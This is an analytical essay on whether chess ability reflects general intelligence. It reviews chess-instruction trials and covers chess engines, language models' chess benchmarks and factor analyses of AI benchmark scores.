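*Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) combined 24 studies of chess instruction, with 40 results from 2,788 young people who learned chess and 2,433 who did not. On average, the chess groups scored 0.34 standard deviations higher, which puts the typical chess pupil above about 63% of the others. The advantage was larger in mathematics (0.38) than in reading (0.25), and longer courses tended to have larger effects.

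This result is less impressive than it sounds, because many things schools try appear to work about as well as chess. ChessBase's *Chess instruction in schools* compares the result with a well-known synthesis by the education researcher John Hattie, in which half of all educational interventions had an effect of at least 0.40.

Another serious problem is that almost all the studies used a passive control group, meaning that the comparison children carried on with their normal school day. The chess pupils got a new game, often an enthusiastic visiting instructor, and teachers who expected them to improve. Any of these might make children try harder at school for a while. An active control group gets another new activity, such as draughts or drama, so both groups get the novelty and attention. If the chess pupils still do better, chess is a much more likely cause.

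Whether a study needs an active control group depends on the claim. A head teacher deciding whether to hire a chess tutor to raise test scores can learn a lot from a randomised trial with a passive control group, because the tutor's enthusiasm is part of what the school is paying for. Someone who claims that chess trains the mind needs an active control group as well.

Too few chess studies have had active control groups for us to tell how much these groups affect the results, but they are more common in studies of music lessons and working-memory exercises. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) compared results from studies with active and passive control groups. The table gives the trained children's average advantage in standard deviations.

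| Training | What the researchers tested | Advantage over passive controls | Advantage over active controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Music | School subjects and cognitive ability | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | School subjects and cognitive ability | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Working memory | Other memory tasks | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Active control groups made the far transfer disappear, but the last row shows that they do not remove every effect. Children who practised one memory task got better at similar ones, whichever group the researchers compared them with.

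The comparison is between different studies, though, and researchers who arrange an active control group may be more careful in other ways, which could explain some of the fall. An active control group can also hide a real effect. Sala, Foley and Gobet (2017), in *The Effects of Chess Instruction on Pupils' Cognitive and Academic Skills*, give the example of chess lessons that improve reasoning and music lessons that improve spatial skills. A comparison might show no difference even though both had worked. Sala and his colleagues suggest comparing chess lessons with free play at the chessboard, which would also let the same teacher take both groups.

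Only one of the 24 chess studies had an active control group. That study measured visual and perceptual abilities, and the chess pupils' advantage was negligible, with an effect size of 0.10.

### Chess against draughts and Go

Sala and Gobet then ran two experiments in Italian primary schools, each with both kinds of control group. In the larger one, 53 children had 25 hours of chess lessons, 82 had 25 hours of draughts and 98 had only their normal lessons. Instructors from the national chess and draughts federations taught the courses. All the children took a six-question test of mathematical problem-solving before and after. After adjustment for age and earlier scores, the chess group averaged 1.64 correct answers, the draughts group 1.75 and the passive control group 1.83. These differences were well within what chance would produce. The chess group also did no better on a questionnaire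 about how they monitor their own thinking.

In the smaller experiment, 52 children in three classes had 15 hours of chess, 15 hours of the board game Go, or normal lessons. This time the games replaced some of the mathematics and science teaching, and one instructor taught both games. The adjusted averages were 2.30 for chess, 1.63 for Go and 2.60 for normal lessons. The chess class and the normal class did not differ reliably. The Go class seemed to do worse than the normal class, but the difference was no longer clearly significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

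Both experiments are weaker evidence than their design suggests. In the larger one, Sala and Gobet assigned classes by convenience rather than at random. In the smaller one, they assigned classes at random, but each activity had only one class, so an effect of the game can't be told apart from a difference between teachers or classmates. The test was also very short and too hard for most of the children. The published averages and spreads for the larger experiment imply a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations in the comparison of chess with draughts, and the true margin is wider because whole classes learned together. The experiment could easily have missed a benefit of 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations.

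### The English trial

A much larger randomised trial took place in England in the school year 2013/14, with 4,009 pupils in 100 schools, according to the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds research in schools. The charity Chess in Schools and Communities ran the programme, in which children aged nine and ten had 30 hours of chess lessons from experienced players, usually in place of music or physical education. The evaluators used national tests the children took in June 2015, about a year after the lessons had ended. *Does Teaching Children How to Play Cognitively Demanding Games Improve Their Educational Attainment?* (Jerrim, Macmillan and colleagues, 2018) found no evidence of an effect on mathematics, reading or science.

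Sala, Foley and Gobet raised two objections to this result. Earlier research suggested that 25 to 30 hours was about the minimum for a short-term benefit, so nobody should expect the same amount to produce a benefit that lasts a year. They also thought the mathematics test was too easy. The average score was 70% and about half the pupils scored above 75%, which left the best pupils little room to improve. Foley was affiliated with the charity that had run the lessons, though the article declares no conflict of interest.

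The objection about timing is a good one if the question is whether chess helps for a few weeks. It is a weaker defence of the claim that chess makes children better thinkers, because an improvement in general ability should last a year. The easy test probably did reduce any measured effect, but it is unlikely to have hidden a large one. Scores had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, so an advantage of 0.34 standard deviations would have raised the average from 70% to about 77%. A trial in 100 schools had a good chance of detecting that, especially as weaker pupils had plenty of room to improve.

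The trial had only a passive control group, which would be a serious weakness if the chess pupils had done better. But novelty and enthusiasm should have helped them, and they still had no advantage. Sala and Gobet made this point a few months after their article with Foley, when they cited the trial to support the view that far transfer is difficult.

These results make it unlikely that far transfer explains much of the gap between players and non-players, which is about half a standard deviation. They don't rule it out, because adult players have spent far longer on chess than any child in these trials.

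### Studies that found benefits

The most interesting positive result comes from a Danish project, described in Aarhus University's *School Chess during Math Lessons*, in which 482 pupils in the first three years of school had a chess lesson in place of one of their four weekly mathematics lessons. *Your Move* (Rosholm, 2015) compared changes in test scores among chess pupils and other pupils, and tended to find positive effects. The effect was statistically significant for native Danish children, but there was none for the children of immigrants.

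Even a result of zero would have been fairly impressive, because the chess pupils had given up a quarter of their ordinary mathematics lessons. But the chess lessons were used to teach mathematics, so Thorndike and Woodworth would have expected some benefit. The published version, *Your move* (2017), reports larger gains among children who were unhappy or bored at school. This suggests that the lessons helped partly by being more enjoyable, and another game might have done the same. The comparison also relies on the assumption that both groups would otherwise have improved at the same rate. With only five schools, one or two particularly good teachers could make that assumption false.

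Researchers in Bangladesh tested a much more concentrated course on children in their fifth year of school. J-PAL's *Chess Training and Skills Development for Primary School Students in Bangladesh* describes a randomised trial with 569 pupils, in which the chess group had 30 hours of lessons over three weeks. Islam, Lee and Nicholas (2019), in *The Effects of Chess Instruction on Academic and Non-Cognitive Outcomes*, found that the chess pupils were more willing to take risks almost a year later. The chess pupils also did better in mathematics and made more consistent choices between rewards now and rewards later, but these two results became less convincing once the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested. If chess had no real effects, one in 20 independent outcomes would still be expected to pass the usual test of significance by chance. Chess had no significant effect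 on other school subjects, creativity or attention.

The finding about risk suggests that chess lessons can have some effect beyond chess. Players have to make decisions without knowing how they will turn out, and they often see a sacrifice succeed, so a change in their attitude to risk is plausible. But a change in what children prefer gives little support to the idea that chess makes them more intelligent.

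The largest effects come from the least convincing study. Ye (2025), in *Research on the application of chess teaching in the intellectual development of young children*, reports on 400 children aged five and six in two Chinese kindergartens. Those who learned chess finished 0.72 to 0.90 standard deviations ahead of the comparison group in attention, memory, logical thinking, patience, self-discipline, mathematics and reading. Chess specialists taught them, while the comparison children stayed with their usual teachers and had no new activity. Ye says the children were randomly divided into groups but also calls the study quasi-experimental, which normally means assignment was not random.

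Ye's statistics don't fit together, either. One of them is a *t* value, the difference between two groups divided by its standard error. For two groups of equal size and *n* children in total, it should be about

*t* = *d*√*n* / 2

where *d* is the difference in standard deviations. For attention, *d* is 0.85, so 400 children should give a *t* of about 8.5. Ye reports 4.23, which would be right for about 100 children. Yet the reported 95% interval for the same difference, 0.65 to 1.05, is about right for 400. All seven outcomes have the same mismatch. It may be only a reporting error, but until someone explains it, the study should count for very little.

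A recent American trial is much better. *Can Chess Improve Math Skills?*, a paper presented at a conference in April 2026, describes 42 classrooms in four schools with many low-income pupils. The researchers randomly assigned classrooms to a control group or to 32 weekly chess lessons with explicit links to patterns, geometry and graphs, then tested the children on those topics. The chess classes improved more, but if the lessons did nothing, differences at least this large would still turn up in about 6 to 8% of such trials (*p*-values between .06 and .08). Some results for particular school years were statistically significant, including those for graphs and patterns in the fourth grade, but testing several topics and age groups makes it more likely that some results will be significant by chance.

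These figures are mildly encouraging for teaching mathematics through chess. They provide little evidence about far transfer, because the children practised the tested topics during their chess lessons. To find out whether chess contributed anything, researchers would have to teach other classes the same mathematics without it.

### What the trials leave open

Comparing pupils who happen to play chess with those who don't cannot fill the gaps left by these trials, because any difference could simply reflect which children take up chess and stick with it. *Investigating the Relationship Between Chess in Schools and Standardised Literacy and Numeracy Scores* (Gardiner, 2025) studied Australian pupils who had progressed beyond beginner level and their results in national tests. A link between chess progress and test results could have the same explanation.

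A convincing trial would assign a large number of classes at random, give the comparison classes an equally enjoyable activity, and test everyone at the end of the course and again a year later. It would also measure how much chess the children had learned, because lessons that fail to teach chess are unlikely to improve anything else. None of the trials described here does all of this.

None of these studies has lasted long enough to show what years of serious chess training do. Thirty hours is enough to learn the rules and some simple tactics, but far too little to acquire a master's store of patterns. Perhaps general benefits appear only after hundreds of hours. Longer courses tend to have larger effects, which gives this idea slight support. But if the recall experiments are a good guide, what a player learns in the later years is even more specific to chess than what a beginner learns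 in the first few weeks.

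## What chess strength shows about engines and language models

Human masters find good moves partly by recognising patterns they have learned over years of study. The first machines to beat them worked differently. A chess engine, a program built only to choose chess moves, can play well with a rough formula for judging positions if it applies the formula to enough of them. An engine's high rating therefore need not come from the mixture of ability and practice that produces high ratings in people, but inferring general ability from chess strength assumes that the cause is the same in both.

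### How an engine chooses a move

An engine starts from the current position and builds a tree, with a branch for each legal move, then for each reply, and so on. As in Shannon's simplest design, it stops after a certain number of plies (a ply is one move by one player) and scores the resulting positions with an evaluation function, such as his sum of piece values. Positive scores favour White and negative scores favour Black.

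The engine then works backwards through the tree using a rule called minimax, which assumes that Black will always choose the move with the lowest score and White the move with the highest. Suppose White has three possible moves, Black has two replies to each, and the search stops there.

| White's move | Score after Black's first reply | Score after Black's second reply | Value of the move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
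| A | +1 | +3 | +1 |
| B | -5 | +9 | -5 |
| C | +2 | +4 | +2 |

Move B wins Black's queen if Black falls for a trap, but Black's other reply wins a rook. Minimax scores each move by the opponent's best reply, so the engine plays C.

A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer with less work. Once the engine has found that A is worth +1, it looks at Black's first reply to B and gets -5. Black can therefore hold White to -5 or worse after B, so the engine skips the second reply because it cannot make B better than A. This saves only one position out of six, but in a real game each skipped reply would have a large tree of its own. With 30 legal moves in every position, a search of eight plies ends in about 656 billion positions. If the engine always tries the best moves first, pruning reduces this to about 1.6 million.

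Ensmenger points out that the evaluation function is the only part of this procedure that requires much knowledge of chess. He also cites evidence that programs sometimes played better with less chess knowledge, presumably because a simpler formula leaves time to examine more positions. The method's characteristic weakness is the horizon effect, in which an engine that searches 12 plies cannot detect the loss of its queen on the thirteenth. Programmers reduced the problem by making engines search further in unsettled positions, such as the middle of an exchange of pieces.

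### Deep Blue

According to Ensmenger, IBM's Deep Blue ran this procedure on 30 processors, each with 16 chips designed for chess, and evaluated 200 million positions a second. At three minutes a move, it could evaluate 36 billion positions, enough to search about seven plies deep without pruning and about 14 with perfect pruning. Ensmenger gives the average depth as six to eight moves (12 to 16 plies) in one place and 17 to 18 plies in another. The arithmetic fits the first figure better, though an engine can search some lines much more deeply than others.

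Deep Blue narrowly won its six-game match against Kasparov on 11 May 1997, when he resigned the last game after only 19 moves. IBM took the machine apart soon afterwards. Six games were too few to give it an Elo rating and could hardly prove it was the better player, but later engines have left no doubt that machines play better chess than people.

Davis had considered what Deep Blue understood about chess after an earlier match, which Kasparov won. He listed some elementary questions that it could not answer:

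- If a bishop is on a black square now, will it ever be on a white one?
- Is there a position in which either side could give checkmate if it had the move?
- What is checkmate?

Deep Blue would have failed this test even if a translator had let it receive questions in English. Bishops move diagonally, so they always stay on squares of one colour, and most children can see this soon after learning the rules. Deep Blue applied the same rules correctly to billions of positions without ever drawing a conclusion from them. A 14-ply search would have found no bishop on the wrong colour, but it would have given Deep Blue no grounds for ruling one out on the fifteenth ply.

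Davis thought Kasparov had won the earlier match by stepping back from the game and working out where the program was weak. A year later this ability was not enough to win. Davis had already allowed for that possibility, and argued that a reasoner who can think abstractly would still be far more creative and adaptable than one who can't, whichever won at chess. If so, a chess rating does not measure the more valuable ability. Hofstadter, who had predicted that only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone at chess, came to a similar view. Ensmenger quotes him as saying that a machine can bypass deep thinking in chess "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". Hofstadter chose to narrow the concept of thinking, which was one of the two responses Shannon had foreseen in 1950.

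### AlphaZero

Deep Blue's programmers wrote its evaluation function by hand, while AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned its own by playing against itself. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) credits AlphaZero with showing that a neural network trained this way could surpass the strongest engines with hand-written evaluation.

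AlphaZero's network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search uses both to select which branches to explore, spending little time on moves that look bad. The search usually finds a better move than the network's first guess, so training adjusts the network to predict the search's move and the result of the game. The improved network then guides a better search, which provides better examples for the next round. Over many rounds, the network learns to predict much of what once required a search to find.

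AlphaZero's method is closer to human play than Deep Blue's was, since learned patterns suggest the moves, but its chess network still had no ability outside chess. AlphaZero also mastered Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) with the same training procedure, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. If a training method also works elsewhere, a high chess score is therefore better evidence about the method than about the trained system.

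Some later engines hardly need to search at all. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project based on AlphaZero's design, has a network with 240 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Bhaskar and colleagues describe its play as close to superhuman even without search. Nobody could therefore tell from game results alone whether a machine at the highest levels of chess had searched billions of positions with a crude formula or looked at a single position with a very good one.

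### Whether chess distracted AI researchers

Ensmenger argues that competitive chess drew AI research away from more general methods. Newell, Shaw and Simon had wanted a program to make good moves for the right reasons, but tournaments reward good moves whatever the reasons. From 1980 the $100,000 Fredkin Prize was also on offer for the first program to beat a reigning world champion. Minimax suited this competition well because it was easy to program and hard to break, and it played better on every new generation of hardware. After a minimax program called Chess 4.0 won the first American computer championships in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned the selective approach that Shannon had preferred. Progress was steady and easy to measure, but the techniques became so specialised that some people described Deep Blue as a machine for playing Kasparov in particular. Ensmenger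 concludes that this work produced little fundamental theory.

The argument is convincing about chess programming but less so about AI as a whole. Showing that chess held the field back would require some reason to think that the same researchers would otherwise have found something better. Ensmenger himself says that many other areas of AI failed to develop in those decades, and most of them had no tournaments to distract their researchers.

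There is also a good case for chess as a test bed. It was convenient in the ways that led to its comparison with the fruit fly, and a programmer could change one component of an engine and measure the effect on its play. Visible progress helped the whole field in the 1970s, when a critical British report led to cuts in AI funding. Ensmenger blames the game itself less than the way minimax came to define it.

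Ensmenger's article appeared in 2011, when the best Go programs played only as well as advanced amateurs. Go has too many legal moves for brute-force search to work well, and some researchers hoped that it would force them to find more general methods. It did, and AlphaZero applied those methods to chess. Ensmenger had written that computer chess, unlike the fruit fly, had no second act, but AlphaZero looks like one. A game can evidently be useful for developing methods even if a high score in it reveals little about the player's other abilities.

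### Language models at the chessboard

An engine's rating is no evidence of other abilities because its builders worked only on chess. A language model, by contrast, is a neural network trained to predict text, then usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems, and it can do many things besides play chess. If such a model plays well without special preparation, general reasoning could be part of the explanation.

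This is roughly the idea behind Kaggle Game Arena, a public platform on which AI models play games against one another. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, which announced the platform in 2025, described games as "a robust signal of their general problem-solving intelligence". It also acknowledged that specialised engines would without a doubt beat every leading language model. Those engines have no general problem-solving ability, so playing strength can't signal it in every kind of system. At most, it could do so among systems that reach their strength in a similar way.

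The first event was a knockout tournament for eight language models in August 2025. The models received positions as text and had no tools. OpenAI's o3 won, and xAI's Grok 4 came second. Matches had at most four games, according to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*, so luck could easily have decided who advanced. Kaggle therefore based its ranking on more than 40 matches between each pair of models. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* lists estimated human ratings of 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4, both ordinary for club players. Engines need an estimated rating of 3000 to enter the leading computer championship.

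By February 2026, two of Google's own models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, had the top ratings. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, says that language models rely on pattern recognition and intuition, much as people do. Kelly also says that the Gemini models' written reasoning refers to chess concepts such as king safety and pawn structure. That is weak evidence about how the models chose their moves, because chess books often discuss king safety, and a model could write a similar remark whether or not the remark influenced its move. A better test would be to change the written reasoning and see whether the move changed.

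The best language models have since improved a good deal. The table shows some ratings from chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a list from late 2026 that uses engines of known strength to match its ratings to the scale of the chess website Lichess. The words in brackets are settings for how much the model reasons before it moves.

| Player | Released | Rating | Games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
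| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | November 2026 | 2243 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | September 2026 | 1996 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | November 2026 | 1867 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 118 |
| Maia-1100, an engine that imitates amateurs | | 1628 | 537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | July 2026 | 1587 | 23 |
| A program that plays random legal moves | | 400 | 2,003 |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | April 2026 | 378 | 38 |
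| GPT-3.5-turbo | November 2022 | -500 | 299 |

Many of these ratings depend on very few games. The 95% interval for Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, runs from 2038 to 2449. But small samples can't explain the strangest results. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model from 2023, is rated more than 1,100 points above GPT-5.5 at every reasoning setting, though GPT-5.5 came out two and a half years later and is far more capable at almost everything else. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct is also rated more than 2,100 points above GPT-3.5-turbo, a closely related model. Using chess ratings to rank OpenAI's models by general ability would put some of them far out of order.

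Some of the low ratings have more to do with illegal moves than with poor choices among legal ones. Under chessbenchllm's rules, a model that plays an illegal move gets one retry, and a second illegal move loses the game. The random player won 1,458 of its 2,003 games, presumably mostly because its opponents made illegal moves, since random moves seldom lead to checkmate. At the high setting, 97.2% of GPT-5.5's first attempts were legal, which means about one illegal attempt in every 40-move game.

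The test setup, meaning the instructions, tools and surrounding software, can also matter a great deal. Bhaskar and colleagues rated GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071, which is 484 points above its rating on chessbenchllm at the same reasoning setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro has nearly the same rating on both (2201 and 2178), so a general difference between the two scales doesn't seem to explain the gap. Something about the prompts, the opponents or the rules for illegal moves seems to have affected GPT-5.6 Sol in particular.

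### Why a model loses

In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) investigated why language models play chess poorly. They had 13 models play more than 800 games. None could beat Maia-1100, and some lost to a player that moved at random. Those models date from 2025, and the best current ones now play better than Maia-1100, so the paper's separate tests of particular skills are of more lasting interest.

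In one test, models had to name the piece on a given square and list its legal moves. In another, they tried to solve puzzles that required several correct moves in a row. For both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 98.5% of the moves they listed were legal. But o3 solved 56% of the puzzles and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 14%, compared with 75% for the chess engine Maia-1100. Gemini therefore didn't struggle with the puzzles because it didn't know the rules.

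In a blindfold version, the models saw only the moves played so far and had to work out the position. The share of legal moves fell from 98% to 87% for o3, and from 83% to 45% for another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. Some models lost games because they did not give their answer in the required format. Poor memory, poor judgement or formatting errors could therefore each lower a model's rating.

Training on chess can also raise a model's rating. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small general model, on chess discussions and games, and then rewarded it for moves that the engine Stockfish scored highly. Its rating rose from 1335 to 1776, above GPT-4.1's, when it was given a list of the legal moves. AI companies seldom disclose how much chess their models were trained on, so it is hard to know whether a strong model's rating comes from general reasoning or from practice, just as it is with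 a club player.

ChessArena uses its own rating scale. Maia-1100 is rated 2220 there and 1628 on chessbenchllm, while the random player is rated 1524 on ChessArena and 400 on chessbenchllm. A rating therefore means little without a known opponent to compare it with. Even the gap between these two players differs, from 696 points on ChessArena to 1,228 on chessbenchllm.

### Chess puzzles that no model has seen

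A model's training data may include many well-known chess positions. *Chess Puzzles* (2025), a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses 100 new computer-generated positions. They come from games that began with six random moves by each side and continued with Stockfish playing at a randomly chosen strength. Stockfish at full strength then identified positions with a single best move that the weaker version had missed, and Epoch AI removed those where the answer was an obvious capture. The model receives each position as a line of text and must name the best move.

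When the benchmark came out in December 2025, before any of the 2026 models, the best score was below 40%. Epoch AI also tested five people on 20 puzzles each (19 for one of them, who had accidentally seen an answer). Players rated 2400 and 2035 both solved 75%. A player rated 2265 solved 50%, one rated 1700 solved 47%, and one with an online rating of 2000 solved 40%. The scores probably don't follow the ratings because of chance, since someone who would solve 60% in the long run can easily solve 50% or 70% of 20 puzzles. The puzzles given to people were also slightly harder than the full set, and models scored 5.4 percentage points lower on them on average.

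Epoch AI says that the broader significance of chess is low but that the puzzles plausibly measure spatial reasoning and planning. Both can be true, because a model might plan well on a chessboard and badly in a software project. But a correct answer doesn't show that the model planned. Deep Blue would have found the move by searching, and Leela's network might have recognised it. The written reasoning that Epoch AI publishes for some models may help settle whether they planned, though it calls for the same caution as remarks about king safety.

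Some low scores on the benchmark also had causes other than poor chess. In October 2026 an outside auditor, Generality Labs, found that several versions of Anthropic's Claude had often used up their allowance of text without submitting a move, which counted as a wrong answer. That month Epoch AI released a new version of the benchmark, which prompts models to continue if they stop too early and to answer immediately if the allowance runs out. The new scores were broadly similar to the old ones, though not exactly comparable.

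### Familiar and unfamiliar positions

In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tried to separate stored knowledge from fresh reasoning. They gave models 500 positions of each of three kinds: opening positions that had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games, new positions reached by ten random moves from each side, and boards with pieces scattered at random. They measured how much worse each move was than the best one, in hundredths of a pawn. They capped the loss at 1,000 and gave illegal moves the same score.

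The table shows the results for two models at their lowest reasoning settings.

| Kind of position | Gemini 3 Flash: average loss | Gemini 3 Flash: illegal moves | Claude Opus 4.6: average loss | Claude Opus 4.6: illegal moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well-known opening | 14 | 0.2% | 35 | 2.2% |
| After random moves | 207 | 8.2% | 434 | 17.0% |
| Scattered pieces | 729 | 51.6% | 830 | 72.0% |

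The increase in average loss is hard to interpret because scattered boards may simply be more difficult. Leela Chess Zero, with two seconds per move, had an average loss of 3.9 on its best kind of position and 53.7 on its worst, nearly 14 times as much. OpenAI's GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, had an average loss about 16 times as high on scattered boards as on familiar ones. Leela, like GPT-5, learned from ordinary games, so unfamiliarity may have hurt both, but difficulty could still explain much of the increase.

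Pleiss and colleagues give more importance to the illegal moves. The rules are the same on every board, so a player that has mastered them should not break them more often because the position looks strange. This is better evidence that the models were relying on familiar patterns, although difficulty may still play some part, because a player whose pieces are scattered at random will often be in check, which makes most otherwise normal moves illegal. Also, 14.4% of Claude's answers were not in valid notation, and the researchers counted these as illegal moves, though they found the same overall pattern with a second notation.

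With moderate reasoning, GPT-5's average loss per move fell by 77% on well-known openings, from about 51 to 12 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), and by 65% on scattered boards, from about 846 to 299. GPT-5 wrote about five times as much before answering on the scattered boards. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, because the proportional gain per word was smaller there. But the absolute gain on scattered boards was much larger, at more than five pawns a move. A program had just filled those boards at random, so GPT-5 can hardly have memorised answers for them, and the improvement seems to come from reasoning, even if the reasoning was still not very good.

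Human masters also depend on familiar patterns, and they lose most of their advantage over weaker players in remembering a board when the pieces are placed at random. Nobody has yet tested people on the positions from this experiment, so it isn't clear how much of the decline is specific to language models.

### A small model with a high score

If a high score on chess puzzles required general understanding, a tiny model trained only on puzzles should do badly. Tang (2026) tested this in *Generalization or Memorization?* by building KinGPT, a model with 25 million parameters trained only on chess positions paired with the best move. Tang compared it with ChessGPT, a language model with three billion parameters that other researchers had trained on chess games, commentary and websites. Those researchers had presented ChessGPT's success at finding checkmates as a sign that it could understand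 and apply the rules.

The best version of KinGPT found the right move 85% of the time on 300 checkmate puzzles, which required 600 moves in total. ChessGPT found it 28% of the time, or 59% with ten attempts at each move. Tang had removed the test positions from the training puzzles, so KinGPT could not just repeat memorized answers.

Tang concludes that pattern-matching largely explains the impressive scores of chess-trained language models. The experiment with KinGPT shows only that a model can do well on these puzzles without language or any knowledge beyond chess. ChessGPT might still get its answers in some other way. KinGPT's skill was also narrow. A version trained only on positions from complete games found the right move in 2% of cases and often failed to produce a legal one. That version had seen about 55,000 positions, compared with more than 13 million for the best one, so it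 is unclear whether the problem was the kind of data or the amount.

### Queen

Bhaskar and colleagues at Princeton University combined an engine and a language model in a system called Queen. It is rated 2697 on the Lichess scale, close to the grandmaster median of 2730, and explains its moves in English. Someone who saw only the rating and the explanations might think that a language model had reasoned its way to grandmaster strength.

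Queen contains Leela's 240-million-parameter network, which processes each position first. A set of connecting layers then passes the results to a small general language model, which writes an explanation and names a move. Bhaskar and colleagues trained these layers on questions about the board, such as which pieces stand on a particular file or what captures are possible. They then trained the system on about 8,400 explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol. At this stage its rating was 1782.

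The rest of the improvement came from a process modelled on AlphaZero's. The system proposed three moves in a position and analysed the position after each one. A second language model merged the three analyses into an explanation of the original position. The researchers used Stockfish to discard explanations that led to worse moves, trained the system on the rest, and repeated the process. Seven rounds raised the system's rating from 1782 to 2697, although the rating fell in one round.

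To see how much Leela's network contributed, Bhaskar and colleagues built a version without it. They gave the language model a written list of the pieces and their squares instead, so it still had complete information about the position. This version lost all 32 of its test games, which gave it a rating of 514, but its true strength could be even lower. That rating should be compared with 1782, not 2697, because the researchers removed the network before the seven rounds of improvement. They did not repeat those rounds without the network, so nobody knows how far the weaker version could have caught up.

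Leela's network was not enough by itself. When Bhaskar and colleagues kept the network but skipped the questions about the board, the rating was again 514. The language model had to learn how to use the information the network provided.

The paper also considers whether Queen merely copies Leela's preferred move and explains it afterwards. In 1,000 positions with at least five good moves, Queen chose a different move from Leela in 54% of cases. This is some evidence against exact copying, but an imperfect copy would also differ often when several moves are almost equally good. Positions with only one good move would make a stricter test, particularly if Queen found good moves that Leela's network had missed.

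Queen can answer questions that Deep Blue could not. It was trained on 13 kinds of question, including whether a position is checkmate, and it answered at least 96% correctly on new positions. But correct answers mean less when a system has practised the same kinds of question thousands of times. Davis's question about the bishop would be a better test, as long as Queen had not been trained on it.

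Queen's explanations are weaker than its moves. Bhaskar and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol grade explanations from one to five for their use of chess concepts, including whether they described each move's purpose accurately. Queen got 2.76, while GPT-5.6 Sol's own explanations got 3.61, though it plays more than 600 rating points below Queen. A model may grade its own writing too highly, but GPT-5.6 Sol also graded Gemini 3.1 Pro above Queen, at 3.30. The researchers also acknowledge that Queen sometimes describes tactics that are not on the board. A human player rated 2697 would almost never claim to see a fork (one piece attacking two others at once) where there wasn't one.

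## Whether AI benchmark scores rise and fall together

A machine's general ability can't be inferred from its chess rating, partly because the evidence linking the two comes from people. Researchers can look for a similar link directly in language models. Developers test each new model on dozens of benchmarks, from competition mathematics to operating a desktop computer, and models that do well on one usually do well on the others. Psychologists inferred *g*, the general factor of intelligence, from the same pattern in people's test scores. If a single ability produces this pattern in language models, a high score on almost any benchmark would be good evidence of broad capability.

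### Extracting a common factor

The analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Because benchmarks use different scales, the researcher converts every score into standard deviations above or below that benchmark's average, then calculates the correlation between each pair of columns. Finally, the researcher uses principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models, called the first principal component. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights alone would increase the variance.

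Suppose three benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.8. Each has a variance of 1 after the conversion, so the total is 3. The three are interchangeable, so they get equal weights of 1/√3, and the variance of the weighted sum is

(3 + 6 × 0.8) / 3 = 2.6

The 3 in the brackets is the benchmarks' total variance, and the 6 comes from counting each of the three pairs twice. The first component therefore accounts for 2.6/3, or 87%, of the total variance, and the other two account for just under 7% each. If the benchmarks were uncorrelated, each component would account for a third.

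For *k* benchmarks that all correlate at *r*, the first component's share is

share = (1 + (*k* - 1)*r*) / *k*

If every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.5, the first principal component explains 67% of the variance in scores with three benchmarks and 51% with 40, so percentages from studies with different numbers of benchmarks are not directly comparable.

Factor analysis, a closely related method, separates the variance that benchmarks share from the variance specific to each. When there is a single factor, a benchmark's loading is its correlation with that factor. In the example, each loading is √0.8, or about 0.89, and the factor explains 80% of the variance. The principal component explains 87% because it also includes some of the variance specific to each benchmark.

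Neither method identifies a cause. If all the correlations in a table are positive, the first component must mathematically give every benchmark a positive weight. A "general" component therefore summarizes the positive correlations, and its size shows how strong they are, but it isn't a separate finding.

### Results for language models

Burnell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* that until about 2023 there were too few capable language models to analyse whether their scores rise and fall together. They analysed the scores of 29 models on HELM, a large collection of language tests, and found three related factors: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling,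 so a broader factor could lie behind all three.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a general factor in the scores of 591 models. Its average loading was 0.81, and it explained about 66% of the variance. A narrower factor covered knowledge, reading and writing. They called the general factor "artificial general ability", but in the paper's subtitle they ask whether the results indicate intelligence or achievement, a term psychologists use for what a person has learned. The question is fair because the models were trained on far more text than any person has read.

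Some later studies report an even stronger common factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten popular benchmarks, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor. The paper presents this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, since many of them seem to measure the same thing.

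*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a first component that explains 90% of the variance, but only 19 models had scores on all five benchmarks. It also reports almost no correlation (0.04) between HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and MMLU-Pro, a set of hard questions on academic subjects. Elsewhere the paper gives 0.42 as its lowest correlation, so the figures are not quite consistent. If 0.04 is right, one possible reason is that nearly all the models recent enough to have been tested on MMLU-Pro did well on HumanEval, which would leave little variation in their HumanEval scores.

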